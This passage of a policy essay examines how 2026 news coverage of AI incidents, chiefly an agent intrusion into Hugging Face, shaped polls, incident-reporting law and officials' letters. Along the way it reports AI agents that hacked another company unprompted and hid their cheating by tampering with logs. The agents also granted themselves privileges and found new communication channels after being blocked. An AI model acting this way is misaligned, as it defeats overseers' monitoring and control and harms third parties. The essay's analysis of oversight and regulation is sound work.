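Another experiment added a developer to the story. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had skipped security tests that might have warned of it. People rated the developer and the AI as causes of the loss about equally. Compared with the earlier experiment, they rated the user as less of a cause, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Mentioning a company's lapse may therefore not lead readers to overlook what its model did. However, the two experiments recruited participants separately, so people were not randomly assigned to read about the developer.

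### Support for regulation

Whole arguments about AI can change what people want governments to do. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier survey experiment, people who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported AI more than those who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Pictures had no effect, even when they showed menacing AIs from films.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that a positive message about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation among 2,142 Americans and raised support for subsidising the technology. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that job losses and damage to mental health engage the public better than extinction does. They were looking for messages that mobilise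 people, not testing whether news misleads them.

None of these messages reported an incident. Someone who supports regulation after reading about a break-in might want stricter security, limits on how companies train models, or a ban, and a single question about "regulation" would not distinguish between these.

### One reading and months of news

Participants in Hou and colleagues' study took 38 minutes on average to complete the whole task. Someone who followed AI news from April to October 2026 could have seen hundreds of headlines, so an effect too small to detect after one reading might have added up. It might also have faded between stories, or better reporting might have cancelled it out. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Petersen and Almor all measured opinions in the same session as the reading, so their results can't show which of these happened.

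The participants also read more carefully than most people read news. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. That makes sense in a study of how a text affects people who have read it, but many people see only the headline of a news story.

People who give more worried answers may not act differently, since moving a rating by a quarter of a point takes no effort, while writing to a legislator or giving up a useful product takes some. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their published article focuses on beliefs.

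### An experiment on a single incident

A direct test would report one incident in several ways. The incident should be invented, because anyone who remembers the Hugging Face intrusion would bring that knowledge to the questions. Suppose that the imaginary company Larkfield leaves a test connected to the internet, and its agent gets into a library's private records without being told to. Each reader would see one of three reports:

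| Version | Report |
| --- | --- |
| Lapse | Larkfield left an AI test connected to the internet by mistake, and the test exposed a library's private records. |
| Unsanctioned action | Larkfield's AI agent got into a library's private records during a test, though nobody had told it to. |
| Both | Larkfield left an AI test connected to the internet by mistake, and its agent got into a library's private records, though nobody had told it to. |

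All three are true. The third is longer, so the researchers should add some harmless detail about the library to the others.

Readers would then say what the main cause was, who is most responsible, and what should happen next, such as better security or changes to how Larkfield trains its models. They should also rate the company's and the AI's responsibility separately, because asking only who is *most* responsible forces them to take blame from one party to give it to another. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault when AI is involved in harm, scores some answers against the facts of the scenario. Using the same check here would separate readers who misunderstood Larkfield's mistake from those who understood it and still blamed the AI.

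The number of readers depends on the smallest difference worth finding. Suppose that is five percentage points, for example between 50% and 55% of readers holding the company most responsible. A starting point near 50% is realistic, since 56% of Britons gave that answer when YouGov, a polling company, asked about incidents of this kind. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which is called 80% *power*. Those choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

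people per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 16 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 1,600

Three versions would therefore need about 4,800 people, fewer than half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people. By the same formula, an experiment with 61 people per version, about the size of Petersen and Almor's, could reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more on a question like this.

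Comparing all three versions with each other gives three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% risk by three corrects for this, but raises the required sample to about 2,100 people per version, or 6,300 in all.

If clearly fewer readers held Larkfield most responsible after the "unsanctioned action" report than after the "lapse" report, critics of the word "rogue" would have good evidence that presenting the AI as the actor protects companies, even when a report doesn't use that word. If readers of the "lapse" report were much less likely to want changes in training, understatement would be harmful too. The best result for journalists would be for readers of the "both" report to blame the company as much as the "lapse" readers did and also want changes in training, because the fuller report's only drawback would then be a few extra words.

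These versions test what happens when a report leaves something out. Testing conflation would take two more versions, both adding that Larkfield had withheld its next model. One would join the events with "so", and the other would give the real reason, a fear of scams. The researchers could then ask why Larkfield withheld the model and count the wrong answers. They should also ask everyone again a month later. If 30% dropped out, they would need to start with about 2,300 people per version to have 1,600 left.

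## What opinion polls show

Unlike experiments, in which participants read only what researchers give them, polls survey people who have lived through months of real coverage. But those people have also had other reasons to change their minds about AI, such as worries about jobs and their own use of chatbots. Comparing two polls is also reliable only if the pollster asked the same question both times, and most of the questions from autumn 2026 have no earlier counterpart.

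### The autumn polls

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, which Public First conducted online on 13–15 September. In the poll, 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, for a total of 63%. About half thought AI leaders who gave such warnings sincerely believed them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

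On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that an even larger share worried about people using models for harm.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% described the pace of AI development as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Nearly as many wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority.

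Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

### A figure that hardly moved

The best evidence against a large effect of the coverage comes from the same poll. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March, which Quinnipiac described as little changed. The restricted launch of Mythos, the Hugging Face intrusion and months of stories about "rogue" AI all came between the two polls. If these had turned people against AI in general, the figure should have risen.

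According to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), the March 2026 figure was already 11 points higher than in April 2025, so the incidents of summer 2026 did not cause that increase.

A small rise could still have gone unnoticed. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* gives the March sample as 1,397 adults. If the September sample was about as large, the margin of error for the change between the two polls is roughly:

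1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,400) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points

The measured change was a two-point fall, so the true change could be from a fall of nearly six points to a rise of nearly two. Pollsters also weight their samples to match the population, which makes the margin somewhat wider. Even this wider range rules out another 11-point jump, but not a small effect.

The question is also a poor measure of fear of runaway AI. Someone could read about the Hugging Face intrusion, conclude that AI might one day escape human control, and still expect a chatbot to be useful at work. Good experiences with AI could also have offset some of the effect of the bad news.

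### Four ways to ask about extinction

Questions about human survival are closer to the subject, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. Before the summer, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, interviewing them just after Anthropic's two leaks and just before the company announced Mythos. Around the beginning of June, a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument asked whether extinction was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The table compares these polls with the two from autumn.

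| Date in 2026 | What people were responding to | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 March to 2 April | The possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| 29 May to 3 June | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% think it likely |
| 13 to 15 September | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
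| 30 September (published) | Future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The 28-point rise in six months between the first and last rows is not reliable evidence of amplification, because the two polls differ in wording and in how many people gave no opinion. YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, which would take much more than for AI to "potentially threaten" survival, as Quinnipiac put it. In the YouGov poll, 18% answered "not sure", while only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Leaving these people out changes the figures to 54% and 74%, which shrinks the gap to 20 points even without accounting for the wording. Some of the remainder may be a real increase, but these two polls can't show how much.

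The word "concerned" is ambiguous as well. One person might be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction because the outcome would be so terrible. Another might think extinction fairly likely but too far off to worry about.

People can also worry about AI without making it a priority. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely didn't name AI, and they made up 25% of all voters polled. The poll came before the summer's intrusions, so it would be worth repeating.

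### Where worry did rise

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. Among conservatives, the share barely changed over the same period, from 45% to 44%.

This is the strongest evidence that fear of catastrophe grew, at least among liberals. But the two measurements are nearly three years apart, and YouGov had already found concern rising during 2025, before any of these incidents. The volume of coverage alone also can't easily explain the difference between liberals and conservatives, since both groups lived through the same summer. They may have read different outlets or been influenced by different politicians. President Trump, for instance, had dismissed warnings about existential risk.

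Other polls point to a recent increase in concern about AI, which suggests that public opinion had not settled. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll on 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain.

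The timing makes it difficult to attribute any of this to the incidents. The British article refers to a series of warnings about AI that same week. Shortly before, an Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and Dario Amodei had called for AI companies to slow down, with support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. All the autumn polls appeared after these events. Someone who became more worried in September might have been responding to the Hugging Face intrusion, to a misleading headline about it, or to industry leaders' calls for a slowdown, and only a response to the headline would be an effect of conflation.

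Worry about work is another plausible cause of concern about AI among young adults. Gallup found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026, the largest increase of any age group. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) connects young people's growing concern with worry about losing jobs. In March, Quinnipiac found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs.

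These worries can mix, as they did when Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota. Theusch said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up the film *Terminator* because "people relate to that". A poll that recorded only that he was worried about AI would not show whether he meant losing his job or the scenario in the film.

### Support for rules was already high

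Americans also thought AI was moving too fast well before the summer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) reports 71% on a similar question in May. The Associated Press figure of 64% in September therefore doesn't suggest a surge, but it doesn't establish that opinion held steady either, because the pollsters offered different answer options. In Pew's poll, 16% were not sure, and 75% of those who gave a definite answer said "too quickly". One could therefore present the Pew and Associated Press polls as showing either a steady figure or a fall of about ten points.

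Public demand for human control of AI also predates the summer's intrusions. In YouGov's spring poll, 80% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, and 75% wanted more regulation of AI. By September, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The questions are too different to establish a trend. But most people already wanted more regulation in spring, so coverage of the intrusions had limited room to win over more people. It could still have strengthened existing support or changed which rules supporters wanted.

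Poll respondents can also mean different things by "human control." Someone who wants a human to make the final decision on a loan application and someone who fears that AI agents will copy themselves across the internet could both tell a pollster that control is extremely important. Only the second is worried about loss of control as safety researchers use the term.

Support for stopping AI development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% preferred a pause and 31% preferred to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A journalist could accurately report from the first poll that nearly half the country wants a pause, or from the second that most people don't.

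### People or machines

Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about people than about autonomous agents, and the CBS News poll found the same order. If the coverage had persuaded most people that the main danger was AI slipping out of control, the order should have been reversed. The results count against the idea that stories about "rogue" agents came to dominate how the public thinks about AI.

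The Quinnipiac poll is weaker evidence about whether those stories had any effect. Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure, so the share who were more worried about agents, 33% in this poll, could have been much smaller in the spring. Respondents who were more worried about one risk may also have worried a lot about the other. Coverage may also have influenced the 52% who were more worried about malicious use of AI, which had long been a common subject in the news.

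Given this result, the 73% may include people who believe AI threatens human survival because terrorists might use it to build a weapon, but who have never thought about misalignment. The 73% is therefore not the share of Americans who fear loss of control, and the fear it measures may not have come from stories about escaping models.

### From "concerned" to "terrified"

Journalists and pollsters also amplified the warnings somewhat. Quinnipiac opened its press release with the words "Following recent warnings about rogue AI agents", then gave the 73% figure. Its description of the question about people and machines used the plainer phrase "autonomous AI agents". Quinnipiac wrote the release after the interviews, so it can't have influenced the answers. But "following", like "after" in some of the Mythos headlines, suggests that the warnings explain the concern, although Quinnipiac reports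 further down that most respondents are more worried about human misuse.

News headlines used stronger language. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) changed "concerned" to "fear". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described everyone in Politico's 63% as fearful, including the 26% who saw only a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore (2026) published *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, though the article gives the figures correctly, including the 22% who saw very little risk or none.

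People can see AI as a risk without being terrified of it. YouGov's spring poll asked about feelings, and respondents could choose as many as they liked: 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". More people may have been scared by September, but the Politico figures don't measure that, and a single poll can't show the change that the word "now" implies.

The Express Tribune reported the same poll under a calm headline. But the article included a link between two of the poll results to another story, about how "OpenAI's rogue agents" had probed Hugging Face before the attack, as if the poll and the agents belonged to the same subject.

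### What pollsters would need to ask

None of these American polls measured whether people had heard of the incidents or what they thought had caused them, so the results can't show whether people confused operational lapses with loss of control. Changes in worry don't settle the question, because an accurate account of the Hugging Face intrusion could make someone more worried without misleading them, and someone whose opinion never changed might still believe that Anthropic withheld Mythos because it escaped.

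A partial exception is the YouGov poll in which 56% of Britons held the company most responsible for incidents of this kind. This is evidence that naming a model as the actor had not led most people to excuse its developer. But it doesn't show what they thought had happened. People could give that answer whether they believed that an engineer had left a connection open or that the company had trained a reckless model.

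A better poll would first ask whether people had heard of particular incidents, including an invented one, such as a break-in by an agent from the imaginary company Larkfield. Suppose 40% say they have heard of the Hugging Face intrusion and 12% say they have heard of Larkfield's. If people who know nothing about the real intrusion also claim to remember it 12% of the time, then about 32% really know about it, since (0.40 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.32. The pollster could then ask those who said they had heard of the real intrusion whether people had failed to secure something, the model had done something nobody asked for, or both.

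Questioning the same people repeatedly would also help. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) describes a survey that put core questions about AI to about 1,300 adults in February and March, then to largely the same people in June and July. With two separate samples of 1,300, the margin of error for a change in a percentage near 50% is about 3.8 points. If the same people answer both times and their answers have a correlation of 0.7, the margin falls to about 2.1 points, because differences between individuals largely cancel out.

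Annenberg's second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. That makes it a good baseline for a third round, which could compare people who had heard of the intrusion with people who hadn't. The comparison would need care, because people who followed the intrusion closely probably also heard the September warnings.

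## How the coverage reaches lawmakers and regulators

Officials often name their sources, which makes it easier to tell what they have read than what poll respondents have read. After July 2026, members of Congress and state attorneys general wrote letters about the AI intrusions, many with footnotes. Readers can use the letters to check which news stories the officials relied on, what they thought had gone wrong and what they wanted done.

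### What the law counts as an incident

Some rules already distinguished between events that headlines conflated. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws, lists four kinds. One is catastrophic harm, and the others concern a model's weights, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer. The EU's voluntary code of practice sorts incidents mainly by the harm they cause. The table compares SB 53 with the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission.

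| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed or stolen weights | Only if this "results in death or bodily injury" | A serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes "death or bodily injury" | No separate class; the harm decides |
| Deceiving the developer | Counts without any injury, if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | No separate class; the harm decides |
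| Deadline for the first report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The European code uses "(self-)exfiltration" for both an outsider stealing the weights and a model copying itself out of storage, which puts a theft and an unsanctioned model action in the same class. It separates them later by requiring companies to analyse the root cause, including what the model did and which safeguards failed. Companies can leave this analysis out of the first report and have until 60 days after resolving the incident to finish it. The extra time seems sensible, since OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their explanations of the summer's incidents after five or six weeks.

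SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", but it counts only cases that cause death or injury, which excludes nearly everything journalists called loss of control in 2026. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and fell far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the clause on deception could apply. In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) reports testimony by METR's president, Chris Painter, that the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. The clause exempts deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. It is harder to decide whether the concealment showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe,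 and the developer makes that judgement first.

California might not require a report even if an AI system broke into another company. Legislators seem to have accepted this, since a California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists changes that include narrowing some incident categories "to those that actually result in harm".

New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, was not yet in force during the summer. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version in March 2026, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and it shares some key definitions with California's law. The final act requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours but drops the outside audits in earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. IRMI says a report must include the date, the reasons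 the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. California requires the same four items, and neither state's list explicitly includes the cause.

The leak of Claude Code's source code would not count as an incident under California's SB 53, because the code contained no model weights. A decision to withhold a model isn't an incident under SB 53 or the European code either. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, so journalists will still depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

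### Letters with footnotes

On 3 August, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman about the Hugging Face intrusion. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), begins its account of events with "Based on public reporting" and quotes Reuters repeatedly. For example, Reuters had reported that an agent "left notes apparently for future versions of itself", and the attorneys general used the same words when they told OpenAI to preserve all materials about such notes. The letter is direct evidence that coverage influenced officials.

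In their letter, the attorneys general blamed OpenAI for not checking that its test was isolated and for not noticing what its agents were doing. Both criticisms fit the record, although the letter also repeated the early explanation that the agents were trying to steal an answer key. The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop tests of this kind until it could show it could control them. A halt would have prevented a repeat of the same accident, but it wouldn't have affected the agents that were only supposed to look things up and instead posted on the German wiki. It would also have left OpenAI knowing less about what its models could do.

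A few days earlier, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they wrote that the models had overcome their controls and that OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". The word "rogue" appears only in the letter's footnotes, which cite OpenAI, WIRED, Reuters and Business Insider. Reuters' one-sentence report on the letter, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026), nevertheless describes "the company's rogue AI agent", which is less restrained than the representatives' own wording. Their request for a briefing was reasonable while nobody outside OpenAI knew the causes.

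House Democrats sent three letters on 10 August. In the one asking Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic's models "left the testing environment to hack another entity". Anthropic had explained 11 days earlier that the connection out of that environment was already open. The letter also raised mass unemployment, which would have made the hearings very broad.

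Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) sent OpenAI a much better letter, which drew on Reuters, Politico and the companies' own disclosures. Its 23 questions covered security and monitoring, as well as what the test's scoring had rewarded, whether the models had the same safety training as public versions, and whether any model had tried to undermine control over later ones. Full answers would have helped to separate the operational lapses from the effects of training.

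Few people heard about these questions. In *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, Stanciuc (2026) observed that almost every write-up covered the request for hearings, although members of the minority party can't convene a hearing or compel a witness. A day later, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the letters to the companies, but repeated the mistake from the letter to the Speaker, reporting that both companies' systems had broken out of their tests.

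By September, Rep. Greg Casar's office had better sources, and its follow-up letter cites the August investigations by OpenAI and by METR and Redwood Research. The accompanying announcement (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026) still called the events "security lapses", which leaves out what the models did.

New details of the intrusion in The New York Times prompted another letter, which Senator Richard Blumenthal sent to OpenAI on 9 September (*Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). His office described the breach as an example of "loss-of-control scenarios", which is defensible under the broad definitions but not under the Safety Report's. Blumenthal called for compulsory independent auditing under a bill that he and Senator Josh Hawley had already introduced in 2025, so the coverage did not prompt that proposal.

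### How a news report became its own confirmation

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, signed the August letter and later issued a subpoena. His office's announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), called the intrusion a "massive" data breach, an "AI lab leak" and an example of the threat from "rogue AI". The first two descriptions suggest that people failed to protect something, while the third suggests that the model was at fault. "Massive" is also doubtful, because *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records* (Knowles, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials.

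Marshall is investigating whether OpenAI broke consumer protection laws, including one on deceptive trade practices. Such an investigation could work well for obtaining documents or punishing a company that misled its customers about safety, but it is poorly suited to finding out why a model attacked another company.

Marshall said the intrusion had shown that people's worst fears about AI "are not just theoretical". The headline of Yaffee (2026) strengthened this to *Alabama AG warns Americans' 'worst fears' about AI are true*. The investigation then appeared in the machine-written OECD database entry that wrongly lists Anthropic's models among those that escaped. According to the entry's explanation, the investigation "further confirms the seriousness and realized harm of the event".

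The investigation had confirmed nothing, because Marshall had only just demanded the documents. It followed a letter that the attorneys general had based largely on news reports, so in the database a consequence of the coverage appeared as independent support for it. Each station passed on a stronger signal than it had received, which is a small example of what Kasperson and colleagues meant by amplification.

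### Actions that followed the news

For other official actions, the evidence of influence is mostly timing. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a new bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the intrusion. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote that recent events had prompted the bill, which would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Two days is a short time to write a bill, so its sponsors had probably started earlier. Even if the intrusion did prompt them, they could have been responding to OpenAI's announcement rather than to news coverage.

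The bill also addresses an inability to stop AI agents, which doesn't seem to have been OpenAI's problem. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days because nobody at the company had noticed, and there is no evidence that it tried and failed to stop them. A kill switch would be more useful in the severe kind of loss of control, where people know what is happening and the system resists.

In early August the White House briefed AI companies on a voluntary framework that lets the government review a model's hacking abilities for up to 30 days before release. An executive order had already called for the framework in June, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, though the timing makes it look like a response to the intrusion. A review before release would not have covered the more capable of the two models that OpenAI identified in July, because it was a research model that the company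 had no plans to release. California's law is better in this respect because it also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of the companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know the standards. Auditors could check whether tests are isolated, whether training rewards cheating, or both, and hiring them does not determine which. The Accord followed two months of coverage, but the timing is not evidence that the coverage caused it.

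News coverage may have only partly shaped the Senate hearing of 30 September. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee titled it "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (*Rogue AI*, 2026). Hawley, who chaired the hearing, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI earlier that month. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that the senator called the company's leadership decisions "reckless" and cited warnings about existential risk. "Rogue" was the press's favourite word, but safety researchers had used it for years, so the senators may not have taken it from a headline. They also heard from a better source than any newspaper, the president of METR, whose staff had read the agents' transcripts.

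### Which remedy for which failure

The witnesses at the hearing recommended different remedies, partly because they were describing different problems. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wanted independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring, and models whose reasoning people can still read. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, pointed out that criminal laws usually depend on human intent, which is hard to prove when an AI agent acts without being asked. He suggested strict liability, under which a company would pay for certain harms even if no one had been careless.

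| Failure | Remedy that fits | Official response of this kind | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational lapse | Isolate tests, protect credentials, watch for intrusions | The 15 states' demand that OpenAI show it can control its tests | Why a model used the opening |
| Unsanctioned model action | Change the training, monitor agents' actions and reasoning, test behaviour independently | Casar's questions on scoring and safety training | People who misuse an obedient model |
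| Badly judged release | Rules on who may use a model and when | The White House's review before release | Accidents inside the company |
| Severe loss of control | A means of shutdown that works even if the system resists | The kill switch bill | Intrusions that nobody has noticed |

OpenAI's response to an outage in early July is a good example of the wrong diagnosis. According to the Center for AI Safety, the trouble seems to have begun when researchers failed to give an agent a file it needed, and it tried to ask other agents for it. The outage came after agents had given themselves administrative privileges on an internal system. OpenAI treated this as a security breach. It revoked the privileges, patched the system and continued training. Within days the agents had found another way to communicate, and they went on to attack Hugging Face.

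Each of those repairs was a correct response to a lapse. But none of them changed the impossible tasks, the training that had made cheating more common, or the lack of monitoring, so the agents still had the same reasons to look for another opening. Closing one opening was not enough, though stricter isolation might have stopped the attack.

The opposite mistake is just as possible. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, told the senators about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had pointed the attacker towards the utility's control network and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. Here the AI was helping the person who used it, so somebody who filed the case under "rogue AI" and called for better alignment research would have missed the cheap precaution that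 worked. (Training a model to refuse such requests could help too, but that is a safeguard against misuse.)

### Does the diagnosis matter?

One could argue that officials don't need a precise diagnosis because the remedies overlap. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the incidents it reviewed in August shared three conditions, all under human control: developers or testers had switched off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Monitoring can catch a thief, a misconfigured test or a disobedient agent, so an official who asks for it will do some good even after misunderstanding what happened. Hawley's version of liability, "if you break it, you pay for it", would similarly give a company a reason to fix both its networks and its training.

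This is a strong reply for the summer's incidents, since nearly all of them began in tests that people could have run more safely. It is weaker for models in everyday use, which have internet access anyway, as Transformer pointed out. The details of a remedy can still depend on the diagnosis. Ohm proposed strict liability for physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. That proposal, like most of California's definition, would probably not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

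Dramatic coverage may also have corrected lawmakers' earlier neglect. Casar and colleagues told the Speaker that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI. Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that many incidents never become public. Reuters reported in July that OpenAI had not noticed the hacking for about a week and that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests. Officials from both parties took up these points more than two weeks before OpenAI published its fuller account.

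Officials mostly took facts from the press. The attorneys general quoted Reuters on the missing monitoring and the agent's notes, as did Casar's questions. These facts would have been just as useful under a calm headline. A footnote doesn't show whether an official would have read the story without "rogue" in the headline, so the dramatic wording may have helped attract attention. That does not excuse errors such as the claim in the letter to the Speaker that Anthropic's models had left their tests.

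### The charge of regulatory capture

Some people think the warnings mainly serve the companies. In November Dario Amodei proposed laws for frontier developers that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to benefit itself, often by making it harder for smaller firms to compete. Sacks was criticising the plan, not the news coverage, but his charge also applies to the coverage if frightening stories help win support for such laws.

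The worry is reasonable, because an audit that costs a few million dollars is a minor expense for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution.

But the charge doesn't fit most of the documents from the summer. The attorneys general wanted OpenAI to stop some of its tests, Marshall demanded its records, and Hawley wanted AI companies to pay for the damage they cause. OpenAI had little apparent reason to want any of this. According to Stanciuc, Altman had visited Washington in June to ask Congress to fund testing instead of requiring government approval of models. The evidence also didn't come only from companies with something to sell. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, and outside researchers found the wiki posts before OpenAI told the public about them.

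Legislators can also write rules that spare small companies. SB 53 applies only to developers of models trained with an enormous amount of computing power, and it reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Regulatory capture would be a more serious objection to a law that made developers of every size pay for the same audit.
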